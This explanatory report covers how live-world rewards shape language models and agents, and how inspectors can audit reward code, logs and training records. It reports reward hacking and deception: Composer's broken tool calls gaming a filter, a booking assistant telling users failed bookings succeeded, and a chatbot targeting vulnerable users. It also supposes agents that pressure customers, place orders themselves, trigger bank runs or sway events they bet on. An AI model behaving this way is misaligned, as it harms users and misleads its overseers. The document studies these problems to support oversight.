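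*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) used 2,113 past questions from Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price therefore serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The model had up to ten turns and three web searches per question. It could also read pages, retrieve financial data and extrapolate trends. Software blocked prediction-market sites and removed results dated after the cutoff, and a second language model checked the remaining results for hints of the outcome.

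The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model never submitted an answer. A guess of 50% always earned 0.75, so the model could always do better by guessing than by not answering. At Cursor, by contrast, Composer could avoid a negative reward by making a broken tool call.

In one of the published transcripts, the trained model forecasts whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. It first read old articles about sanctions and lowered its estimate to 8%. It then found a report from April that the two countries were negotiating, and raised its estimate to 75%. After reading the whole article, it noted that the talks went through intermediaries, while the question required Trump to be there in person. It submitted 20%, and the meeting didn't happen.

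After training, the model answered almost 100% of questions, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues attribute this to the model repeating fewer searches after empty or blocked results. Some of the original attempts presumably exceeded the limit of three, so part of the fall may be due to the model learning not to make requests that the software would refuse.

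In the paper's headline result, the trained model did better than four commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which has since been superseded. On 265 questions, a difference of 0.002 is too small to mean much. More importantly, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, better than any of the models. The team deliberately made the set hard by excluding questions on which the market already gave one outcome a probability above 90%, but the market's forecasts still scored 0.189. The experiment is good evidence that training improved the model's calibration, but only weak evidence that it made the model a good forecaster.

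The models in this comparison did not have access to the market price. With access, all of them scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's score, and none reliably beat it. A reward for accuracy is the same whether a model copies a good forecast or does the research, so the team also hid the price during training.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their model forecast the same question on several dates as new articles appeared. Each forecast earned its own reward from the eventual outcome, so 1,028 Polymarket events yielded 3,965 training tasks. For questions with more than two possible answers, the Brier score sums the squared errors across all answers and can reach 2. On new questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while a version trained on only one date per event reached 0.668. Training on several dates helped most for forecasts made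 more than two weeks before the outcome.

The team then tested separately how well the model found evidence and how well it used it. They gave the articles found by the original and trained versions to several models without tools. Those models' forecasts were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles. When both versions used the same articles, the trained version's forecasts were about 0.06 better. Training had therefore improved the model's use of evidence much more than its searches. A notebook that carried the model's thoughts from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the reward for each date didn't depend on whether the notes were useful later.

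Both models are agents, since a single reward reinforces a whole series of searches, page visits and calculations. The reward is still a short formula containing a probability and an outcome, as it is for a model that answers once from prepared text, so an inspector would have to read the code that runs the episode to tell the two kinds of model apart. These agents could only search and read an archive and do calculations, so their actions could not affect the events they were forecasting.

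### How normalisation can undo a proper score

Both Turtel's team and Ye's trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Both teams left out the division, which keeps updates at a similar size from one question to the next but can also make a proper score reward exaggerated forecasts.

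Suppose the true chance is 70%, the reward is the negative Brier score, and the model gives two answers, 0.7 and 0.8:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Update for 0.8, after subtracting the mean | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Update for 0.8, after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

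Before the division, the exaggerated answer loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, and training slightly discourages it. After the division, the gains and losses are the same size. The larger number scores better seven times in ten, so training encourages it, and would then encourage 0.9 over 0.8 for the same reason.

Ye and colleagues derive the general result for large groups. If outcome $k$ has a true chance $q_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ happens, then training pulls the model towards

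$$\tilde{q}_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the answers cluster tightly around 0.7, this target is about 0.84, and it moves closer to 1 as the answers shift towards it. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can instead flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after training with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Without the division, however, some answers became gibberish or a mixture of Chinese and English, and the team had to add penalties for that. In Ye's experiments, the division made the probabilities steadily worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely occurred. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, as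 would an inspector who checked only the reward function, which is the same in both versions.

### Forecasts that people act on

These models trained on past events. Turtel and colleagues mention ongoing work on learning after deployment but do not test such learning. A model that learned from forecasts it had published could affect its own reward, because people act on forecasts.

Take an invented case in which a widely read model forecasts whether a small bank will collapse this month. The chance of a collapse is 20% if the model publishes a forecast of zero, but a higher forecast leads more depositors to withdraw their money:

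$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

A forecast of 67% is accurate, since publishing it makes the chance of collapse 67%, and its average Brier score is 0.22. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 90% and gets a better (lower) average score of 0.10. The scoring formula hasn't changed, but the model now gets a higher reward for starting a bank run than for giving an accurate probability.

Most forecasts have far less influence than this. Predicting a hurricane, for example, does not make it more likely. But questions about prices are common in these datasets (cryptocurrency and finance made up 34% of the training questions in *Do Your Own Research*), and a price can respond to a forecast within minutes. Whether the model can affect the reward therefore depends on the subject of the question, who reads the answer, and whether they read it before the outcome is known.

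### Trading profit

A developer could also reward a forecasting model for the money it makes. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used profit to evaluate models, but not to train them. For each of 1,265 Polymarket questions, they simulated buying one contract on whichever side was priced below the model's estimated probability, and added a cent to the price for costs. Their best model made $52, or about 4 cents per question, while OpenAI's o1 made $39. The market's prices were still more accurate than the best model's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.151 against 0.190. A bet can pay off when the model's forecast reflects information that the price doesn't yet include, even if the price is usually more accurate.

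Profit of this kind would be a poor way to teach honest probabilities, because the forecast affects the reward only through the choice of side. If a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance is 70%, buying one earns 9 cents on average after the extra cent, whether the model's forecast was 61% or 99%.

An agent may also be able to influence an event after buying contracts on it. One of the Polymarket questions was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. A forecasting model can only guess, but an agent that holds the contracts and can send email could suggest questions about Ukraine to reporters. Its profit would look the same in the account as profit from a good guess. A simulated trade of one contract gives the model no such opportunity and doesn't move the price.

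### Laboratory measurements

In a laboratory, the developer wants the model to affect the result. If a model proposes recipes for a superconductor, it should receive a higher reward when a sample made from its recipe superconducts.

Researchers have trained protein models on physical measurements. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* describes a model that takes a protein's structure as its prompt and generates an amino-acid sequence to fit it. Training uses measured stability in place of human preference, which makes the model more likely to generate the sequences that proved more stable in experiments. A review, *Steering generative models for protein design*, describes a similar model trained on measurements to generate brighter versions of a protein called CreiLOV, with a limit on how far it could drift from the original model.

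*WeightLoop* (2026) is closer to a continuous loop because measured results update the model that chooses the next experiment. The updates use programs written with the help of GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek. Four scientific models trained this way made 5 to 19% smaller errors than the same models trained on the same results with a standard optimiser. However, the measurements came from existing public datasets, so no laboratory ran new experiments based on the model's choices.

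Companies that run automated laboratories want to use experimental results as rewards. Lila claims that its facilities provide "the reward signal the model needs to learn", but gives no method or results. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, a talk about work at Periodic Labs, Agarwal (2026) lists physical laboratories as reward functions under "What's next?" and warns that they are slow. If an experiment took three days and the developer updated the model every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, the model would be updated 14 times before the result arrived. Agarwal therefore wants training software that can handle very stale data.

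A measurement can also be wrong in a way that a model learns to exploit. In the process Agarwal describes, an instrument records how a sample scatters X-rays, and software identifies the material from the pattern. A recipe might produce an impurity that the software misidentifies as the intended material, and training would then favour that recipe. Another laboratory could find the error by remaking the sample and testing it with a different instrument.

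## What an inspector can infer from the code that assigns the reward

A second laboratory can repeat a measurement, but nobody can repeat a customer's decision to buy something. Suppose an inspector opens two companies' training code and finds these two invented graders. The first runs unit tests:

```python
def reward(answer):
    results = run_tests(answer, tests)
    return 1 if all(results) else 0
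```

The second looks up an order:

```python
def reward(episode):
    order = orders.get(episode.order_id)
    return 1 if order.status == "paid" else 0
```

Each is three lines long, and the inspector can work out what every part does:

| Code | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `run_tests(answer, tests)` | The reward depends on how the saved program behaves, and anyone can rerun it | Whether the model wrote the program in one attempt or after fifty commands |
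| `if all(results)` | One failed test costs the whole reward | Whether the tests cover what users need, and whether the model could edit them |
| `orders.get(episode.order_id)` | The reward comes from a shop's records, and each episode has an order number | Who placed the order, and when the software looks it up |
| `order.status == "paid"` | Only payment counts, whatever the size of the order | Whether the customer wanted the product or understood the price |
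| `else 0` (second grader) | Every unpaid order earns the same | Whether the customer declined, the card failed or the best advice was to buy nothing |

An inspector can learn more from the unit tests but can't conclude from them that the model is a tool, because developers also use tests to reward agents that work for an hour before submitting a program.

The second grader fits at least three very different models. One answers questions honestly, and some customers buy. Another tells everyone that only two are left and the price goes up at midnight. A third has access to customers' saved cards and places the order itself. Suppose each handles 1,000 conversations:

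| | Paid when the conversation ends | Still paid after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 100 | 95 |
| High-pressure seller | 140 | 80 |
| Agent that places orders itself | 300 | 60 |

If the software checks the order's status when the conversation ends, the agent that places orders gets the most reward. With the same three lines, the honest assistant gets the most reward if the software waits 30 days and the shop changes the status of refunded orders.

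### The cases compared

The four questions about live-world rewards have these answers for the main cases:

| Case | Who or what supplies the signal? | Can the output change it? | Actions and time before the reward | Route to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Users, by thumbs | Yes | One reply; time unpublished | Probably a reward model, then an A/B test |
| Meta AI | Users, by hearts | Yes | One reply; time unpublished | Reward model |
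| Therapy chatbot | Simulated users | Yes | One reply; immediate | Direct |
| AdLlama | Facebook users, by clicks | Yes, once published | One text; clicks collected beforehand | Reward model |
| Cursor Tab | Programmers | Yes | One suggestion; seconds | Direct |
| Cursor Composer | Programmers | Yes | Dozens of actions; up to an hour | Apparently direct, then tests before release |
| OpenClaw-RL's personal agent | Users and their computers | Yes | One action; until the next message or result | A language model as judge |
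| Forecasts from prepared text | Past events | No | One forecast; outcome already known | Direct |
| Forecasts from the model's own searches | Past events | No | Up to ten turns; outcome already known | Direct |

Tab and Composer both get their rewards from the same kind of people, who can react to what the model does. The clearest difference between the two systems is how many actions the model takes before the reward, which is also the clearest difference between the two kinds of forecaster. An inspector who wants to tell tools from agents should therefore start with the fourth column.

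The third column is more useful for predicting what might go wrong. If a model's output can change the signal, the model can learn to flatter or pressure whoever supplies it. Otherwise, flattery and pressure won't raise the reward, though training may still teach other bad habits, such as exaggerating probabilities.

### The code around the grader

To find out how many actions the "paid" grader covers, the inspector needs the code that runs each episode. That code usually limits the number of turns and lists the model's tools. The model could have placed orders during training if the list includes `place_order`, but not if its only tools were a product search and a way to send messages.

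An inspector can also recognize agent training from the code that updates the model. An agent's transcript contains both the model's own text and text returned by its tools, and training should reinforce only the model's text. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting agents to search the web for evidence about events due the next day. Their software treats the search queries as the model's actions and masks the search results, so the update ignores them. A mask like this is good evidence that training included tool use, even if the company calls its model an assistant.

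Sometimes the evidence is in the reward itself. The forecasting agent that Ye and colleagues trained gets a score for accuracy plus a term for correct formatting:

$$R_t = S(p_t, Y) + \lambda_{\text{ans}}\,(f^{\text{ans}}_t - 1) + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\,(f^{\text{tool}}_t - 1)$$

Here $S$ is the score for the forecast $p_t$ once the outcome $Y$ is known. The value $f^{\text{tool}}_t$ is 1 when every tool call uses a name that the environment recognises, and lower otherwise. With $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ at 0.2, a value of 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.1. The last term would serve no purpose for a forecaster that only reads prepared text, so an inspector can infer from it that the model is trained as an agent. Ye and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the formatting terms don't change which forecasts are best.

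The choice of rewarded event can rule out some kinds of cheating. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the booking assistant told simulated users that failed bookings had succeeded because it was rewarded for their approval. A grader that checked the booking system instead would have found no booking and given no reward. Similarly, the "paid" grader gives no reward for falsely telling a customer that a payment went through, though it may reward other lies.

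The attribution window is often just as easy to find. RLinf's code sets a 10-second limit, so if a programmer studies a suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it, the code has already counted it as rejected.

Reward weights are usually plain numbers in a configuration file, although the inspector also needs to know how widely each grader's scores spread.

### Discarded data

A filter that discards examples is part of the effective reward. Cursor found that Composer exploited one such filter by making broken tool calls, so an inspector should check whether the model's behaviour can affect which examples the filter removes.

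In *FutureWorld*, the model apparently can't avoid a bad score by getting a question discarded. The software sends the model forecasting questions at 20:00 and looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the next day. Over five days, it failed to find an average of 35.65% of the outcomes, for example because a source was late or an event was postponed, and the team discarded those questions. The model's forecasts couldn't have caused such delays.

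The filter can still distort the forecasts if some outcomes are easier to find than others. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, the software finds the outcome 80% of the time, because the event makes the news. If it doesn't, the software finds confirmation 57% of the time. The share of events among the examples that remain is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.57} \approx 38\%$$

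Training would then teach the model to predict 38% instead of 30%, even though the grader uses a proper score. These rates are invented, but together they would mean discarding 36% of the questions, about as many as *FutureWorld* did. The inspector can find the discard rule in the code but would have to look up the missing outcomes to measure the bias.

### Same code, different customers

Even with all these files, the inspector doesn't know which behaviour these people will reward in this interface. Han and colleagues at Meta had this problem with hearts, a signal "defined by users, not by researchers". An inspector can learn from the code exactly what counts as a heart, but not what a chatbot will do to get one.

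Suppose two shops use identical training code with the "paid" grader. The first sells printer ink to office managers, who ignore countdown timers and leave if the conversation drags on, so its model becomes brief and accurate. The second sells limited-edition trainers to people who are afraid of missing out, and its model learns to mention how few pairs are left. If the first shop later adds one-tap payment, impulse purchases may rise and pressure could start to work there too, without any change to the training code.

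Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, and that training on real interactions makes such specialisation natural. Programmers at a bank and at a games studio could reward different habits through the same code, so an inspector who approved that code once would have learned little about how the resulting models differ.

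A bad behaviour may also get its reward from only a few people, like the 2% of simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. A grader that reads only "paid" does not record who those people are.

### Rewards an inspector can query

An inspector can learn much more from a frozen reward model, because it can score replies that nobody ever sent. With Meta's heart model, for example, an inspector could take 1,000 saved replies, add "Bye! Take care" to each and count how many scores rise. If 900 did, the inspector would have good reason to expect, before any training, that a chatbot trained on the scores would add needless goodbyes.

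An inspector could also change a correct date to a wrong one. The score might barely change, because the heart model's scores were a poor measure of factual accuracy. Han and colleagues also checked whether longer replies scored higher, and found a weak correlation of 0.10 between length and score.

Sorting real replies by score and reading the top few hundred can suggest flaws that the inspector hadn't thought to test for. When Meta's team examined high-scoring replies, many were farewells or had an emotional or empathetic tone. The inspector needs realistic conversations and the exact version of the reward model that the developer used. The results show which replies the reward model scores highly, and these can differ from those that the users it imitates prefer.

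When the reward comes directly from users' actions, an inspector has no reward model to query. Cursor's software records an acceptance when a programmer presses the Tab key, but no file contains a score for a suggestion that Cursor's model didn't make. The inspector could train a model to predict acceptances from old logs, as other researchers have done with GitHub Copilot, but its predictions would only approximate the reward, and Cursor's model never trained on them. Showing new suggestions to programmers would give better evidence, but the inspector would need Cursor's help to run that experiment on its users.

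An inspector can also query simulated users and language-model judges. However, Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts. A developer who wants to reward return visits may therefore be unable to build a good reward model for them, and an inspector would have the same difficulty predicting them.

### Releases chosen by A/B test

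Developers can also select for return visits without including them in any grader, as OpenAI may have done with the April 2025 update that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. An inspector could then read every grader and find no mention of return visits.

A rough calculation shows how much this kind of selection could matter. Suppose a company tests five candidates and releases the one with the highest return rate. Among candidates, flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with return visits, so most of the difference in return rates comes from other things. The best of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen version's flattery will therefore be above the candidates' average by about

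$$0.3 \times 1.16 \approx 0.35 \text{ standard deviations}$$

After five releases, the increase adds up to about 1.7 standard deviations if each new set of candidates varies around the previous winner as widely as the first set did. This could happen even if the company used the same honest grader throughout.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally that selection can change what a system learns even when its reward stays the same. In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained the agent half a point in the current round but lost it a full point in the next. Training counted only the current round, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with an ordinary algorithm it did.

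The team then added population-based training, which trains several copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. One likely reason is that copies that had cooperated earlier were now benefiting from it, so they scored well and survived. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve performance but the training method doesn't lead the system to learn it. The incentive to cooperate was hidden under the ordinary algorithm, and adding selection revealed it.

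They also simulated a news recommender that could improve its accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by changing its users, who became more interested in the topics they saw and stopped visiting if they disliked the articles. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the users' interests also drifted further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't improve their accuracy by changing the users.

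Releasing the winner of an A/B test is a slower version of the same selection step, with managers making the choice. Krueger and colleagues did not study company releases, and a handful of them may have a much weaker effect than hundreds of automatic replacements. The effect also depends on how the test assigns users to versions. If each user keeps the same version for a month, that version can benefit from habits it created in the first week. If users switch versions every day, much of that benefit goes to another version. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar idea, moving each copy to a different environment at every step, which largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

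A release rule can also be automatic. If Meta blocked versions with low heart scores, as Han and colleagues suggest, an inspector could find that rule in the release software. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, used their own judgement when they decided to launch despite testers' doubts.

### Tracing a path from action to reward

An inspector can look for some incentives before training starts. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the model's decision, the reward and relevant things in the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The model can have an instrumental control incentive on a node $X$ only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward, because otherwise the model couldn't get more reward by influencing $X$.

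Applied to a forecast, a heart and a paid order, the test gives these results:

| Reward | Paths from the decision to the reward | What the model could gain by influencing |
|---|---|---|
| Score for forecasting a past event | forecast → score | Only the score, through the forecast |
| Heart from a live user | reply → user's mood → heart → reward | The user's mood |
| Paid order, model can only send messages | message → customer's beliefs and feelings → payment → reward | What the customer believes and feels |
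| Paid order, model can place orders | The path above, and order placed by the model → payment → reward | The customer, or the order itself |

In the forecast's diagram, the outcome also has an arrow to the score, but no arrow runs from the forecast to the outcome, because the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Turtel and colleagues trained on events of this kind. If people read the forecast before the outcome is known, the diagram may need that arrow. For example, a widely read prediction that a bank will fail could help cause the failure.

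The last two rows show that, with the "paid" grader, the test helps most in checking whether a path to payment bypasses the customer, which an inspector can tell from the tool list. The test is less helpful when the path goes through the customer. The diagram is the same for an honest assistant and a high-pressure seller, because a customer may pay after correctly understanding the product or after panicking about stock levels.

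The formal definition compares two averages. Let $U$ be the reward, and let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had if the model had chosen another action, $d$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every policy that gets the highest possible reward,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

The left-hand side keeps the model's actual choice but gives $X$ the value it would have had under $d$. Suppose "only two left" leads to payment 30% of the time and a plain description 20%, entirely because the first makes customers feel hurried. If the seller sent the first message but customers felt as calm as they would after the second, the rate would fall to 20%. The two averages differ by 10 points, so the seller has an incentive to make customers feel hurried.

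Some incentives are harmless. A forecasting agent's searches affect the evidence it reads, and therefore its forecast and its score. This gives the agent an incentive to control what it reads, as a researcher should.

### Removing a path

Everitt and colleagues use the same diagrams to redesign rewards. In their example, a recommender gets a reward for clicks and could increase its reward by making users' opinions more extreme and so easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the real user's opinion no longer raises the reward.

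Meta's heart model similarly removes the path through the live user. During training, the heart model scores the chatbot's replies, so no live user's mood affects the score. The chatbot still learned to write needless goodbyes, because the heart model had learned from people whose moods affected whether they gave a heart. Everitt and colleagues anticipate part of this problem when they warn that the predictor must estimate what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. A heart model trained on replies that worked by flattery would give high scores to flattery, even with no live user involved.

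The path through users can also reappear over several versions of a chatbot. If a company trains each new reward model on reactions to its latest chatbot, each chatbot can influence the tastes that determine its successor's reward. An inspector who looks at a single training run would see a frozen reward model and no path through users.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the method to "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. The generalised method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed without the model's influence.

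They demonstrate the modified objective with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. Under the modified objective, the software scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent may use the short path. The shop's equivalent would be to score "only two left" as if customers had stayed calm. The expected reward for that message would then fall from 0.3 to 0.2, the same as for the plain description.

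To do this, the shop would have to know how customers would have behaved if they had stayed calm. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't generally identify the quantities needed for effects beyond one time step, so a developer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions. An inspector can still check part of the work, because the code should show where the substituted value comes from, and that value must not depend on the model's action, even indirectly.

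Removing a system's incentive to influence users also doesn't stop it from influencing them. In a simulated recommender, the modified objective slowed the change in users' preferences, but even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, so that side effects are unlikely to do harm, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. For example, a shop assistant with no incentive to hurry customers could still hurry them by accurately reporting that stock is low.

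### From an incentive to learned behaviour

The path test is reliable only if its diagram is accurate. An inspector who forgets that traders read a model's price forecasts will leave out the arrow from forecast to price and wrongly conclude that the model can't gain by moving the market. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that users of the test must know the causal relationships and that it can't compare the strength of different incentives. They also analyse one decision at a time, although the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

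Even in a correct diagram, a path doesn't prove that the model learned anything bad. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that the training method reveals and one that the system pursues. A model may never try the behaviour, may lack the skill for it or may get more reward from something else. If a model writes countdown messages at a constant rate of one in 100,000 replies, a training run of 50,000 replies has a 61% chance of containing none. Without an example to reinforce, training can't directly make countdowns more common.

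This is weak protection in practice. Williams and colleagues relied on random sampling to find replies with higher ratings, and their chatbot still became harmful within a few rounds.

A system can also learn a behaviour that does not serve its objective. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without selection between copies. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, although training was meant to count only the current round. An agent that usually cooperates has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation coincides with high rewards even though it lowers the current round's reward. Goodbyes coincided with hearts in a similar way.

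These limits matter if a law or treaty refers to what a model intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same graphical conditions apply to intentionally causing an outcome and to having an instrumental control incentive. A model can intend an outcome, in the paper's sense, only if there is a path from its decision to the outcome and on to the reward. If that path exists, it is always possible to construct a case in which the reward depends entirely on the outcome, but the real case may be different. An inspector could therefore use a missing path to help clear a developer of training a model to manipulate voters, but would need evidence of the model's behaviour to show that it had learned to manipulate them.

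### Does a live-world reward mean an agent?

A model trained on a live-world reward is not necessarily an agent. The simplified reward that Jain and colleagues published for Tab, for example, covers only one suggestion and one response. An inspector who classified all such models as agents to save time would misclassify Tab, as well as the models trained on ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, Meta's heart reactions and AdLlama's ad clicks.

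The rule can also miss agents, depending on how the inspector applies it. Afifi and colleagues trained a forecasting agent on questions whose outcomes were already known. The outcomes came from real events, but during training the grader compared the agent's probability with a 0 or 1 stored in a dataset. An inspector looking for a connection to live users or events would find none and might classify the model as a tool.

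An inspector wouldn't find the mistake by reading the grader, since the same formula also suits a model that answers once from prepared text. Composer's simulated training is a clearer mismatch, since it rewards long series of actions without any live user.

It works better to ask how many of the model's actions one reward reinforces, and which of those actions can change something outside the training system. Composer takes dozens of actions, including edits to a user's files, so it is clearly an agent. The forecasting agent also takes many steps, but its tools only retrieve information and calculate, which might justify a less strict rule. OpenClaw-RL's personal agent is harder to classify because it can take a long series of actions on a user's computer, but each reward covers only one of them. Both questions concern only training, so they don't cover a developer who trains a model on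 single replies and later runs it in a loop with tools.

For the "paid" grader, an inspector could tell from the turn limit and tool list whether the developer trained a model that can place orders itself. The inspector could not tell from them whether that model was the honest assistant or the high-pressure seller, because both may have had the same tools, the same number of turns and the same three lines of reward code.

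## What records and legal powers would let an inspector check more

The conversations themselves would answer much of what the "paid" grader leaves open. An inspector who read a few hundred of them would soon see whether the model kept telling customers that only two pairs were left, and could compare that with the shop's stock. Five kinds of record would have filled gaps in the earlier cases:

| Record | Case | What it would have shown |
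|---|---|---|
| Who saw which output, from which model version | The therapy chatbot with simulated users | That the harmful replies went to the same 2% of users |
| Each reaction and its time | Meta's heart-trained versions | How much of the 28% rise in hearts came from shorter conversations |
| What the filter discarded, and why | Cursor Composer | That broken tool calls were becoming common on hard tasks |
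| The weights of each run, and each reward's scores | ChatGPT, April 2025 | How much the thumbs ratings counted against the primary reward |
| A/B results for every candidate | ChatGPT, April 2025 | How far HH beat its rivals on daily returns, and whether flattering candidates tended to win |

With version numbers, an inspector could also tell which of the mental health crises that the Times linked to ChatGPT happened while HH was in use. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists other questions about the April update that OpenAI's posts left unanswered, including who authorised the release and what score the model had to reach.

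Engineers have their own reasons to keep such records. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends saving every attempt in full, with a separate score for each part of the reward, because a total of 0.42 doesn't show how the model earned it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of its training logs every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The audits counted sessions lost to errors, checked for large groups with exactly the same score (often a sign of a constant answer), and rebuilt what the three best sessions in each environment had produced.

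### Recomputing rewards from logged events

The simplest check has four steps:

1. The developer gives the inspector a cryptographic hash of the whole log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the log.
2. The inspector picks examples at random, including some that the filter discarded.
3. For each one, the inspector looks up the original event, ideally in a system that the developer doesn't control, such as a payment company's records.
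4. The inspector runs the filter and the reward code on the event and compares the result with the reward used in training.

If 1% of the rewards were wrong, about 300 examples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A hash proves only that nobody has changed the log since the developer handed over the hash. In the earlier example, the high-pressure seller had 140 paid orders per 1,000 conversations, of which 80 were still paid after 30 days. If the shop deleted the 60 refunds before making the hash, the remaining rows would still match it, and the seller would appear to have made more lasting sales than the honest assistant. The payment company's own records could reveal the missing refunds. Nobody outside Meta has a second record of who pressed a heart, so an inspector there would depend on Meta's log.

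When users delete conversations for privacy, they leave gaps in the records an inspector needs. If they have deleted 5% of the conversations since training, the inspector can't recompute the rewards for those conversations, or easily tell a user's deletion from one made to hide something. The developer could keep a dated hash of each deleted conversation, which would show that a record had existed without preserving its text. Even pseudonymous chat logs can identify people, so an inspector would probably have to read them on the developer's machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends log-inspection tools and random sampling of logs.

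### Proving which data trained the model

Even a genuine log may not be the one used to train the model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a record that ties the data to the weights. At every update, software stores fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after, and links the entries in a chain so that changing one entry breaks the rest of the chain. A random selection of updates is then rerun to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the model.

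Suppose the developer hides $k$ undeclared updates, and the software reruns each update with probability $p$. Ignoring what the fingerprints reveal on their own, the chance of rerunning at least one hidden update is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 95% for 300 hidden updates but under 10% for ten.

On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Those increases are small, but the largest models are far bigger. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge or extract the disguised program that signs the record. *OVIG* (2026), which also reruns parts of training, notes that full cryptographic proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to deploy for large models.

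For Meta's reward model, a witness could show that training used a particular million replies and their labels, but not that a person had pressed each heart. The reruns would match even if the labels were fabricated.

*SciCheck* (2026) considers someone who forges a training record by skipping part of the training and filling the gap with copies of earlier snapshots of the model. Its check compares each snapshot with the one taken exactly one pass through the data earlier, since honest training doesn't produce repeated snapshots. An inspector could look for similar copying in a log of user reactions, where a copied stretch might repeat the same intervals between events.

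Another approach leaves a mark in the feedback. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), an AI grader's judgements carry a hidden pattern, and an auditor looks for its trace by querying the trained model. The auditor compares the suspect with $M$ models trained without the marked feedback. If $b$ of them score at least as high as the suspect, then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+M}$$

If none of 99 reference models scores as high as the model being tested, $p$ is 0.01. This test could show that a developer had copied a particular grader's judgements, but ordinary users' heart reactions don't contain the mark it relies on.

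Special hardware could also issue receipts for training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests these might show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but says that knowing this alone may not be very useful. Verifying what goals a model was trained to follow remains an open problem.

### Comparing versions before and after

An inspector can instead look at what the live signal did to the model:

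1. The developer supplies the version saved just before the signal entered training and one saved afterwards.
2. Both versions answer the same prompts, some of which include notes about users like those in a chatbot's memory.
3. People or another model compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
4. The inspector counts any suspicious habits and tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

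This can take surprisingly few answers. In Meta's experiment, 0.72% of the baseline's replies contained "bye", compared with 2.0% of the moderate version's. The formula used earlier for ad clicks gives

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{0.0072 \times 0.9928 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{(0.0128)^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

replies from each version. The hard part is knowing to count goodbyes, which is why the blind comparison comes first.

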